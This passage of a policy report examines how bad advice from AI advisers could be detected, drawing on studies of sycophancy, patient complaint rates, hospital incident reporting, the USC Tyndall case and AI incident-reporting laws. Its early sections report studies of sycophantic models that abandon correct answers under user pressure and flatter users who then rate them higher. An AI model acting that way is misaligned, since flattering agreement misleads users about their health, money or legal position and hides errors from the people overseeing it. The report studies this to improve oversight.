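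This was an observational study, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Experiments avoid some of these problems. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed conflicts in their lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. They rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more.

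Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from "put accuracy first" to "agree with the user even when he is wrong". They first measured how often each version's final answer was correct after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on a five-point scale.

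| Instructions to the model | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | – |
| None | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Be mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Be strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.52 |

Users liked the most accurate version least. They also failed to distinguish the version without special instructions from the strongly agreeable one, although the agreeable one gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. Naveed and Fain acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Accuracy and satisfaction were measured on different tasks, and the satisfaction task, about a four-day week, had no correct answer, so users could not have noticed a wrong one. Users may also have found the accuracy-first version cold. The experiment would be worth repeating with medical questions and a version that disagrees warmly.

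High ratings don't show that advice had any effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated the quality of AI advice 3.72 on average and human advice 2.63, but neither changed what they did when money was at stake.

Users may also return to an AI that gives bad advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or using no AI. Compared with the neutral group, those with the sycophantic AI became relatively more inclined to take their problems to an AI instead of to friends and family. The shift was small, 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and came largely from feeling understood. Such a shift makes repeat use a less reliable sign of good advice, and it also makes friends and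 relatives, who are among the few people who might notice a bad answer, less likely to hear about the problem.

### Harm that somebody can see

Even clients who suspect that the advice was wrong will rarely complain if it seems to have done no harm. *Relationship between complaints and quality of care in New Zealand*, the study behind the 4% reporting rate, compared injured patients who complained with those who did not. The odds of a complaint were 11 times higher after a serious permanent injury than after a temporary one, and 18 times higher after a death. Complaints are therefore a better guide to the worst outcomes than to ordinary ones. They also depend heavily on relatives, who have to make the complaint when a patient has died.

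Recent lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice fit this pattern, though their claims are still unproven. The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in his lungs. David Rosenthal of Washington alleges that it helped him choose drugs and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that he ended up in hospital with mental health problems. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a third case, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce her anti-seizure medication before she died.

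Each case involves a death or medical emergency that somebody connected with a chatbot and took to a lawyer. A person who took ibuprofen with warfarin on a model's advice and bled a little would probably do neither. Lawsuits also arrive late. Rosenthal was in hospital in 2025, and news of his suit came in October 2026. A provider should still examine every such case for an error that might be continuing.

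### Knowing where to complain

Britain has a separate regulator for each group of health professions, and patients struggle to find the right one. The Professional Standards Authority oversees these regulators. Two of its staff, Venables and Rossetti, describe confusion among patients, professionals and organisations about how to complain and to whom in *Barriers and enablers to making a complaint to a professional regulator* (2025). Healthwatch Kingston's *Patients need clearer, more accessible complaints systems* (2025) summarises research for the authority in which people often saw the regulator as a last resort.

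AI advisers make complaints harder to collect, because a patient may never have heard of some of the companies behind an answer. Nobody can rely on the patient's doctor to pass the problem on, either. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 90 of 115 respondents had never discussed information from an AI with a health professional.

### Who stays silent

Some people know where to complain but choose not to. Healthwatch England (2025), a statutory body that speaks for patients, found that 56% of people who had received poor care from the National Health Service took no action and only 9% complained formally. Of those who did not complain formally, 34% didn't believe the service would use the complaint to improve, and 33% expected no effective response. Healthwatch Trafford's *NHS complaints system lets people down, warns patient champion* (2025) adds that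 30% thought the service would not consider the matter serious enough and 20% feared that complaining would affect their treatment.

Pessimism about complaining is partly mistaken. Which?, the British consumer organisation, describes research by England's care regulator in which 58% of people who had kept quiet about a concern regretted it. Two-thirds of those who had spoken up said that the provider solved the problem quickly and that the service improved. The regulator used these figures to encourage complaints, so it had a reason to choose favourable ones.

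Users' willingness to complain can also change over time. An article in HSJ, a health management journal, reports that 39% of people who experienced poor care complained formally in 2014, compared with the recent 9%. If the two polls are comparable, formal complaints could have fallen by three-quarters without any improvement in care. A provider whose complaints are falling should first check whether users have become less willing to complain.

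Some groups of patients are also less likely to complain than others. In the New Zealand study, the odds of complaining were about one-fifth as high for elderly patients as for younger ones (odds ratio 0.2, 95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.4). The odds ratio was 0.3 for patients of Pacific ethnicity and for those in the most deprived areas. Nobody has shown that these groups are as unlikely to complain about chatbots.

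If they are, an error that mostly affects one of these groups will be hard to see. Suppose that half of the health-advice model's 1,000 harmful answers go to older users, who complain one-fifth as often as younger ones. Of the 40 complaints, about 33 will come from younger users and 7 from older ones. The faulty update then adds 1,000 harmful answers, all to older people on warfarin. The number of harmful answers doubles, but complaints rise by only a third, from 40 to about 53. If everyone complained equally, the provider would expect 80.

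### A report button inside the answer

The easiest improvement is a button beside every answer labelled something like "This may be wrong or harmful". Users then don't have to work out where to complain, because the provider or deployer can forward the report to whoever is responsible. The button should be separate from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, since "I didn't like this" and "this could hurt somebody" need different treatment. Pressing it should be enough to file a report. Any further questions should be optional and should not ask for proof, because users who have to argue a case may decide that the problem isn't serious enough to report.

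A user's complaint becomes an incident report, a structured account of harm or near-harm that any witness can send to a provider or an authority. Software can fill in most of the technical details.

| What to record | Who supplies it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the exact answer | Software, with the user's consent | Lets an expert read the actual advice and match reports about the same case |
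| Model version, standing instructions and search tools | Software | Ties the report to the product as it was that day |
| What the user did with the advice | Reporter | Separates a bad answer from an injury |
| What happened, and when | Reporter | Shows how urgent the case is |
| Whether a professional has contradicted the advice | Reporter | Adds evidence that a layperson could not supply |
| The reporter's relationship to the user | Reporter | Shows whether the account is first-hand |
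| Age group and language, if the reporter agrees | Reporter | Helps to reveal groups that rarely report |

Privacy concerns may deter people from complaining. A user who asked about a drug interaction may have discussed their marriage earlier in the same conversation. The complaint form should show which messages it will send and let the user remove any of them.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

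A complaint button collects reports only from users who doubt the answer while it is still on the screen. Many other users will learn later that the answer was wrong, from a pharmacist after a few days or from a court after several months. The provider could therefore ask users again later, and choose the time according to the kind of advice. A week may be enough for a question about painkillers. For a question about a legal deadline, the provider should ask shortly after the deadline. The outcome of pension advice may take decades to become clear.

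The follow-up should ask users what happened, not whether they were satisfied. A user who is happy with bad advice can still correctly answer questions such as "Did you take the two medicines together?", "Did you need medical care?" and "Has a professional told you something different?" If ASIC had asked its 64 clients only whether they were happy, it would have learned little about the advice.

Following up a random sample of answers would find very few of the harmful ones. A 1% sample of the model's 1,000,000 monthly answers would contain about 10 seriously harmful ones, and if 30% of users replied, the provider would hear about three. The provider would do better to concentrate on risky subjects, such as drug doses, chest pain and court deadlines. Some users will be too ill to reply, so the provider cannot count silence after a risky answer as a good outcome.

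Late reports are also useless if the provider has already deleted the conversation. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations for their historical analysis because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. A provider could ask users who receive high-risk advice for permission to keep the conversation longer. It should also preserve any conversation as soon as somebody reports it.

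### Reports from relatives

The daughter who wrote to the medical board about her father's warfarin could not have used a report button if the advice had come from an AI app, because the conversation would have been on his phone. Relatives need a public form that works without an account. It should accept a rough date, the name of the app and whatever they remember of the advice, with a screenshot if they have one.

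People who complain about someone else's conversation with a chatbot should not automatically get to see any of it. Otherwise, an abusive husband could report his wife's chatbot to read what she had told it. The provider can accept information from anyone but disclose private messages only to the user or someone with a legal right to see them. If the user is alive and able to respond, the provider can ask them for permission to look up the conversation. If the user has died, it will need a procedure for confirming who is entitled to act for them.

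### Mistaken and malicious reports

If reporting is easy, many reports will be about sound advice. About 14% of the time, participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey disagreed that an accurate answer was accurate. Far fewer people would file a report, but if users of the health-advice model reported only one in every 1,000 sound answers, the provider would still receive about 1,000 mistaken reports a month, along with the 40 about seriously harmful answers. Some mistaken reports will come from people who received correct but unwelcome advice, such as that they have no legal case.

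Software can sort these reports by subject and likely severity before experts read the most worrying transcripts. The provider should also have experts check some of the reports the software ranked lowest, especially if the software is the same model that gave the advice, because it may repeat its mistake. Nobody should lose access for reporting in good faith. Even a mistaken report can show that an accurate answer was worded so badly that a user understood the opposite.

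Malicious reports need different handling. A competitor could file hundreds of them, or a group could campaign against answers it dislikes on abortion or vaccines. The provider can compare screenshots with its own logs and count the separate people who report a problem rather than the reports. It can also limit how many reports an account may send in a day, as long as a pharmacist who sees several cases can still report them all. Unverified reports alone should never trigger a sanction, however many there are, but a sudden flood of them is a good reason to read some transcripts quickly.

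### Answering the person who reported

The first reply to a complaint should protect the user. Someone who reports the warfarin answer may already have taken ibuprofen, so the reply should open with advice to contact a pharmacist or doctor and a list of the signs of bleeding that need emergency care. Clinicians should write this text in advance so that the model that made the mistake doesn't improvise it.

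The next reply should give a case number, say who will review the report and set a date for an answer. A complainant quoted in the Professional Standards Authority's *Parliamentary Bulletin* (2025) asked for clear time frames and openness about what regulators can do. When the review is over, the provider should say whether the advice was wrong and what it has changed. According to Healthwatch Kingston's summary, people complain mainly to protect future patients, so "we have corrected this answer" may matter more to them than an apology or a month's free subscription. These recommendations are based on what complainants say they want. A provider could test them by sending different replies to randomly chosen reporters and checking who reports again when they next meet a harmful answer.

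The provider also has a reason to play down serious reports. Users should therefore be able to send the same form to an outside authority, and any report of a death or a hospital stay should go there automatically.

### What ratings can be used for

OpenAI still believes that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and a sudden increase after an update is a reason to read transcripts. Users are also well placed to judge whether answers are confusing, rude or needlessly evasive, and their ratings can reveal these problems.

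A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence than a complaint, because it can mean that the advice was right or that it was what the user hoped to hear. Providers should not treat it as proof of safety, dismiss a complaint because the user originally liked the answer, or use average ratings to decide which of two versions gives safer medical, legal or financial advice. Reviewers should read some conversations with a thumbs-up as well as those with a thumbs-down, or they will miss errors that pleased people.

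Training on ratings carries the greatest risk, since the model can learn to give bad advice that users fail to recognise. Filtering the ratings through a second model may not solve this. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and is used to train assistants. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference to the AI, choosing the answers it scored highest did little to change how often the answers encouraged such deference. For advice that could injure somebody, an expert's judgement of accuracy should therefore override the ratings, both in training and in deciding whether to release an update. After April 2025, OpenAI adopted part of this rule by committing to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even if users in its tests liked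 the new version.

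## Getting reports from employers, colleagues and deployers

Users often can't tell that advice was bad, but the people who work beside an adviser sometimes can. A nurse sees how a surgeon operates, and a hospital sees what happens to the surgeon's patients. Licensing boards rely on colleagues and employers to report what patients miss. These sources know far more than patients do, but they leave much of it unreported.

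### Doctors who know about a dangerous colleague

*Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, by DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, reports a 2009 survey of a random sample of American doctors in seven specialties. Of the 2,938 eligible doctors, 1,891 replied. Seventeen percent (309 doctors) said that in the previous three years they had had direct personal knowledge of an impaired or incompetent doctor in their own hospital, group or practice. Two-thirds of them had reported the most recent case to a hospital, clinic, professional society or other authority.

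Among doctors in hospitals and clinics, 76% had reported the colleague, compared with 44% in practices with one or two doctors. The researchers suggest that doctors in small practices may depend on colleagues for referrals or may not know how to report. Graduates of foreign medical schools were also less likely to report than American graduates (45% against 73%), perhaps because they feared retaliation more.

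The survey also asked the 309 doctors why, if ever, they had stayed silent. The most common reason was that somebody else was dealing with the problem (19%), followed by the belief that nothing would happen (15%) and fear of retribution (12%). The percentages are of all 309 doctors, including those who had never stayed silent, so each reason was more common among those who had.

The true reporting rate is probably below two-thirds, because some doctors won't admit to not reporting. The survey also counted telling one's own hospital as a report, so it can't be used to work out how many cases reached a licensing board. But a commentary in NEJM Clinician points out that incompetence is not always clear-cut. DesRoches and colleagues accept that some respondents may have mistaken a difference of opinion about treatment for incompetence, so some of the decisions not to report may have been reasonable.

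### Injuries missing from the hospital's own files

Hospitals also ask staff to record individual injuries in an internal incident system, whoever was to blame. To check how well this works, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified injuries among Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, then asked the hospitals for their incident reports. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that the systems had captured 14% of the injuries. Staff had not thought of another 61% as something to report. The remaining 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Most of the gap therefore came from what staff thought they were supposed to report, and fear of reporting can explain only part of it.

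The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals answered questions about 266 injuries. They had recorded 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had recorded the rest. They were no more likely to record severe injuries than temporary ones. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm.

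The figure rose from 14% to 35% partly because the second study accepted any surveillance system, not only incident reports. Reviews of medical records caught 54% of the recorded injuries and real-time monitoring caught 40%. Neither method depends on a nurse or doctor filing a report.

Hospitals reported few of the 94 recorded injuries to outside bodies. Federal or state rules required them to report 15, and they reported five of those, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. They reported another seven voluntarily. In total, they reported 12 of all 266 injuries, or 4.5%. That is close to the 4% of serious, preventable injuries that led to a complaint in New Zealand, although the American figure includes milder and unpreventable harm.

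### How hospitals avoid the National Practitioner Data Bank

Hospitals must also report a doctor to the federal register, the National Practitioner Data Bank, when they revoke or restrict the doctor's privileges (permission to practise there) for more than 30 days because of competence or conduct. The Data Bank's *Hospitals* page says that hospitals must also search the register when a doctor applies for privileges, and every two years afterwards. These searches are of little use if the doctor's last hospital reported nothing.

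Before the register opened in 1990, the federal government expected 5,000 of these reports a year and the health care industry expected 10,000, according to Public Citizen's *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*. Modern Healthcare's *System Failure* found that roughly 10,000 arrived in the first 15 years, about 700 a year.

Many hospitals have never filed a report. HHS OIG found that about 75% had reported nothing by the end of 1993. Public Citizen put the share at almost 50% in December 2007, and Coronis Health (2023), a company that sells services to hospitals, cites a federal figure of about 45%. A hospital leaves this group permanently once it files a report, so the share should have kept falling, but it has hardly moved since 2007. Some small hospitals may have had nothing to report, and the early forecasts may have been too high, but it seems unlikely that so many hospitals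 had no serious problem with any doctor in 33 years.

A hospital can legally avoid reporting a doctor. It can suspend him for 29 days, ask a colleague to observe his operations without formally restricting him, or let him resign before it opens an investigation, since a resignation during an investigation is reportable. Hospitals have a reason to do this because a report may embarrass them as well as the doctor. A hospital that breaks the reporting rule faces only a weak penalty, the possible loss of some legal protection for its internal reviews of doctors.

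### What USC knew about George Tyndall

George Tyndall was the main gynaecologist at the University of Southern California's student health centre from 1989 to 2016. Hundreds of current and former students accused him of sexual misconduct during examinations. He denied wrongdoing and died in 2023, before his criminal trial.

The clinic's practice was to have a female chaperone at intimate examinations, so there was often a witness. The U.S. Department of Education (2020) found that chaperones had complained since the early 1990s. They said that he photographed patients and drew a curtain so that the chaperone couldn't see the examination. Their complaints achieved little, and some patients told the department that they had given him the benefit of the doubt because a chaperone was there.

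In 2010, the clinic's director asked a university lawyer and the official in charge of sex discrimination complaints about a new complaint from a patient. According to the director's notes, both thought it would probably not succeed, partly because there were no similar complaints. The lawyer denied saying this, and the official did not remember the conversation. At least five other patients had in fact complained since 2000. The university kept its personnel records in several places and had no central system for spotting repeated complaints about one employee.

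Three years later, eight chaperones took their concerns to a nurse supervisor, Cindy Gilbert, as the Los Angeles Times' *A USC doctor was accused of bad behavior with young women* (2018) reports. She told the director, who referred the matter to the university's investigators. They interviewed seven employees and one patient and found no policy violation. Gilbert and several chaperones said nobody had questioned them. The director then told Tyndall that Gilbert had complained about him. Tyndall began asking satisfied patients to email his managers, and he said scores of patients sent praise.

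In 2016, Gilbert went to the campus rape crisis centre instead, and staff found a box of photographs of patients in Tyndall's office. The university put him on leave two weeks later, after he had seen another 18 patients. Its investigation concluded that he had harassed students, but in 2017 it let him resign with a payment. USC (2018) says he told the university he was retiring from medicine. The university did not inform his patients, and it did not report him to the state medical board until March 2018, after he had asked for his job back and about a month after reporters began questioning its staff. It said the law had not required a report, but that in hindsight it should have made one.

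### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation separates the people who collect safety reports from the people who punish. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration but cannot fine anyone or take away a licence. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the system as a model of confidential reporting.

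Pilots also benefit from reporting. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. But a doctor who reports a colleague gets no personal benefit and may lose a friend or a source of referrals.

Part of aviation's success may not transfer, because a pilot shares the danger of a flight, whereas an adviser is not exposed to the risks of a patient's treatment. The reports are also voluntary, so they can reveal a new hazard but cannot show how common it is.

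### Who sees an AI adviser's mistakes

An AI adviser has no colleagues in the ordinary sense, but several groups of people can see its mistakes.

| In a hospital | Around an AI adviser | What they can see | Why they may stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The deployer | Its own users' conversations, and sometimes what happened to them | Embarrassment, liability, a contract that forbids disclosure |
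| Colleagues | The provider's staff | Test results and complaints from many deployers | Loyalty, fear for their jobs |
| A nurse or chaperone | A professional who uses the tool | Wrong answers as they appear | It is quicker to correct the answer and carry on |
| The next doctor | A clinician, lawyer or accountant who helps the user later | The damage | Nobody mentioned an AI |

Deployers are the most important of these groups because they can connect advice with outcomes. A hospital that offers a model to its patients may hold both the conversation about ibuprofen and the record of the bleed. But a deployer can easily avoid embarrassment by switching to another model and saying nothing. Other hospitals would then have to discover the same fault, as Tyndall's next employer might have had to. Contracts should therefore leave deployers free to disclose safety problems, and a deployer that drops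 a model because of unsafe advice should have to report why.

Professionals who use an AI tool will catch many errors before they cause harm. A doctor who notices a wrong dose and deletes it has prevented an injury, so she may see nothing to report, like the hospital staff in the 2008 study. But the same model may give the same dose to someone who doesn't notice. A near miss involving an AI adviser is therefore worth reporting, even if the person who caught it thinks it's trivial.

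Clinicians who treat users afterwards often don't learn that an AI was involved. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people who get a harmful answer from the health-advice model later see a clinician about the result. If 22% of them mention the AI, as in the survey on rare diseases, clinicians will know about roughly 44 cases. If clinicians report 67% of those, the rate at which doctors reported colleagues, the provider will hear about 29. At the 14% rate of the 2008 incident systems, it will hear about six. If clinicians asked every patient "Did an app or chatbot advise you on this?", the provider would hear about 134 cases at the higher rate and 28 at the lower. These numbers are illustrative, but asking that question may increase reporting more than improving the form would.

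The provider's staff see problems across many deployers, but they may have little legal protection if they report them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that whistleblower laws often cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. They also raise the question of contractors, who may have weaker protection than employees or none. This matters if an AI adviser's provider hires outside doctors or lawyers to grade its answers, because they would be the first to recognise a dangerous one.

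Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of them (5%), while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts had exposed the rest. Faults that companies quietly find and fix rarely appear in such a database, so the real share is probably higher. The researchers also found no evidence of a formal incident report in 83% of the cases where they considered the EU's reporting rule relevant. This figure doesn't measure lawbreaking, because software coded the cases from public texts and the EU rule was not yet in force for most of the period.

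Automatic monitoring won't replace human reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. Those incidents were technical faults, and a confident wrong answer about warfarin would probably be harder for software to detect than an outage.

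### Which incidents the law covers

The main AI laws on incident reporting cover either certain high-risk uses or catastrophes, so they mostly don't cover ordinary bad advice, even when it injures somebody.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | In force in December 2026? | Would the warfarin case count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Not in practice | Only if the system is high-risk and the injury serious |
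| EU code for general-purpose models | Provider of a model with "systemic risk", to the AI Office | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health | Yes; the code is voluntary, but the duty behind it is binding | Yes, if the injury is serious and the provider learns of it |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes | No |
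| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model, to the state | 72 hours | No, from January 2027 | No |

Article 73 applies only to "high-risk" AI, so it probably doesn't cover the warfarin case, in which a general chatbot answered a question about ibuprofen. High-risk is a legal category for listed uses, such as assessing creditworthiness, and for AI in regulated products such as some medical devices. Deployers of these systems will have to report a serious incident to the provider immediately, then to the authorities. Serious incidents include serious harm to a person's health, even if the AI caused it only indirectly.

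The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (ComplexDiscovery). Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the postponed rules to define a high-risk system. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists incident reporting among the duties of the high-risk regime.

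The duties for general-purpose models matter more at present. They have applied since August 2025, according to Cooley, and the AI Office's full enforcement role began a year later. Under the code, serious harm to one person is enough to require a report. If the warfarin patient almost bled to death and the provider learned that its model's answer had contributed, it would probably have to report the case. It would not have to if he only had a nosebleed and stopped taking the ibuprofen. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A single office can therefore collect the reports about a chatbot from the company that made its underlying model.

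California's law, in force since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries resulting from the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Wrong advice about ibuprofen would not qualify even if it put thousands in hospital. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note. California also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, but an engineer worried about drug interactions would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

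*National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September 2026 by Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, groups its recommendations under three headings: proportionate regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the whole health system, and trust, transparency and predictability. The chairs write in their foreword that people want reassurance that "concerns are heard and acted upon". The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme already accepts reports about medical devices, including AI that counts as a device. The scheme is best known for collecting reports of drug side effects, so a hospital that introduces an AI tool should tell staff that they can also use it to report problems with the tool. A general chatbot that isn't sold as a medical device may still fall outside the scheme.

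### A completed report

Suppose a hospital offers the health-advice model through its own app. An emergency doctor there treats a man for a bleeding stomach. He is on warfarin, and he says the app told him he could take ibuprofen. The doctor tells the hospital's safety officer, who finds the conversation and files a report the same afternoon. The form below is adapted from a template by Sidhu and colleagues, in which reporters describe what the system did before they speculate about causes, and say how certain they are.

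| Field | Entry | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Report type | Initial report, sent on 14 June at 16:40 to the provider and the regulator | Known |
| Reporter | Hospital safety officer; the hospital keeps the emergency doctor's name on file and does not pass it on | Known |
| First occurrence | 3 June, the date of the earliest such answer in the hospital's logs | Estimated |
| Detection | 14 June | Known |
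| End | Continuing: staff asked the model the same question ten times today and got the same answer eight times | Known |
| System | Health-advice model; version number and the hospital's standing instructions attached | Known |
| What the system did | Told a user who had mentioned warfarin that ibuprofen was safe for knee pain, with no warning about bleeding | Known |
| Harm | A man of 71 had a stomach bleed after four days on ibuprofen and is now stable | Known |
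| Other patients at this hospital | Six received the same answer; staff are phoning them | Known |
| Users elsewhere | Other deployers may offer the same version | Unknown |
| Suspected cause | The provider's update of 2 June; the hospital changed nothing that week | Estimated |
| Action so far | The hospital has switched off drug questions in its app | Known |

The hospital reproduced the AI's mistake within minutes, and the provider can check the report by asking the AI the same question. A nurse who reports a surgeon can't rerun the operation, so her report may come down to her word against his.

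The safety officer reported the problem before knowing why the model had gone wrong, because only the provider can establish the cause and other patients could bleed in the meantime. Follow-up reports can correct the dates and add the cause, as long as each includes the first report's case number.

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether one failure that harms many people counts as one incident or many. When an update is faulty, the provider should open one case, link every report to it and keep a separate count of the people affected. Otherwise, 50 hospitals could each file a report about one patient, and each report would look like an isolated mishap. USC made a similar error when it treated complaints about one doctor as separate events.

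### Mandatory or voluntary, named or confidential

Reporting should be mandatory for providers and deployers and voluntary for individuals. Bommasani and colleagues report that this is the usual division in other fields. Companies can keep records and meet deadlines. A legal duty on every nurse and pharmacist would be hard to enforce and might deter someone who noticed a problem late from admitting it.

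A duty to report probably helps, but it isn't enough. In the 2018 hospital sample, hospitals reported 5 of the 15 injuries they were required to report and 7 of the 79 they weren't required to report. The numbers are small, and the injuries that had to be reported were probably different in kind from the others. Experience with the Data Bank suggests that the wording of the duty also matters, because hospitals can stay just below a threshold. A duty to report "serious harm caused by the model" would lead to long arguments about causation, whereas a hospital can check in a day whether "a user needed medical care after following the model's advice".

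Some researchers want mandatory reports of every incident and near miss, while others worry that a duty this wide would produce more reports than the authorities could read. A workable compromise would be to require an individual report within days for each death or hospital stay, and a monthly count of everything else, sorted by subject and model version. The count should be due even when it is zero, because a false statement is easier to punish than a missing report. The Data Bank already asks hospitals to attest that they have submitted every reportable action.

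Organisations should report under their own names, because the provider will need to ask them for logs. Individuals need more protection. An anonymous report protects its author best, but nobody can ask the author which version of the model gave the answer. Confidential reporting avoids this problem if an outside body holds the name, as NASA does for pilots. Individuals should be able to choose between anonymous and confidential reporting. In a small team, colleagues may guess who wrote an unnamed report, so the law must also forbid retaliation.

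Professionals may also fear punishment for having relied on the AI. A doctor who passed on a model's wrong dose must admit her own mistake to report the model. Licensing boards could borrow aviation's rule and agree not to discipline an honest error that the professional reports within ten days, while patients kept their right to sue. Some careless doctors would escape discipline, so the rule should exclude recklessness and repeated errors. Some leniency is probably still justified, because one doctor's report could protect every other user of the same model.

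Some doctors had stayed silent because they expected nothing to change, so DesRoches and colleagues also recommend giving reporters confidential feedback on what happened next. For an AI adviser, the provider could simply tell the emergency doctor when it corrected the warfarin answer and how many other people had received the wrong one.

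## Checking advice that nobody has complained about

Complaints and incident reports both depend on somebody noticing bad advice and deciding to report it. A licensing board can also look for bad advice itself, either by trying to predict at the outset who will give it or by checking the work of practitioners nobody has complained about.

### What medical school and exams predict

*Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School Is Associated with Subsequent Disciplinary Action* (Papadakis et al., 2004) searched old student files for early signs that a doctor would later be disciplined. Between 1990 and 2000, California's medical board disciplined 70 of the roughly 6,330 doctors who had graduated from one San Francisco medical school since 1943. The researchers compared the files of 68 of the disciplined doctors with those of 196 other graduates, matched by specialty and year. They graded the negative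 comments about each student's conduct without knowing which students had later been disciplined.

Serious comments, such as notes that a student resisted feedback or needed constant reminders about ward duties, appeared in 38% of the disciplined doctors' files and 19% of the other doctors' files. Medical school grades and national exam scores did not distinguish the two groups.

Such comments are still a poor basis for excluding anyone, because discipline is rare. Of 10,000 similar students, about 100 would later face discipline, and 38 of those would have a serious comment on file. About 1,880 of the other 9,900 would have one too. Only 2% of the students with a serious comment would later face discipline.

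In Alberta, doctors with lower licensing exam scores were somewhat more likely to face complaints. *Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians’ Future Performance* (2024) covers 539 family doctors, of whom 38 had at least one complaint that the regulator did not dismiss. The odds of such a complaint were 0.6% higher for each point lost on the first attempt at the exam. The paper multiplies this by 100 to get 60% for one standard deviation (100 points), but compounding gives about 80%. The true figure could be very different, because the estimate comes from fitting eight predictors to only 38 cases. The study also can't show how much harm the exam prevents by keeping people out, because every doctor in it had passed.

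Benchmarks are the AI equivalent of these exams, and there is no reason to expect their scores to predict harm much better. But a provider can run a benchmark on every version of a model, whereas most doctors sit their exams once.

### Checking professionals at work

In several Canadian provinces, the regulator sends a doctor to a colleague's practice to read and discuss a sample of charts, even if no patient has complained. This can reveal errors that patients would never recognise. But the warfarin doctor's advice about ibuprofen might not be in the chart, because he gave it in passing and the patient bought the tablets without a prescription.

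Since the end of 2012, British doctors have had to renew their licences every five years through a process called revalidation. Each year the doctor discusses his work with an appraiser, usually another doctor, and brings records of training, complaints, and feedback from patients and colleagues. A senior doctor then recommends whether the General Medical Council should renew the licence. The doctor assembles most of the evidence himself, so revalidation is better at dealing with weaknesses he knows about than ones he doesn't. A doctor who wrongly believes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin has no reason to mention it. The effect on patients is also hard to measure, because nearly every practising doctor goes through revalidation, so there is no lasting control group.

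Cases that a regulator opens on its own initiative can lead to misconduct findings unusually often. Sklar, Taouk and colleagues studied 15,887 complaints about lawyers in Victoria, Australia, between 2005 and 2015 in *Characteristics of Lawyers Who Are Subject to Complaints and Misconduct Findings*. The regulator had started only 2% of the complaints, but half of those led to a misconduct finding, compared with 5% of complaints from clients and the public and 7% of those from other lawyers. The regulator probably acted mainly when it already had strong evidence, so opening ten times as many cases would not produce ten times as many findings.

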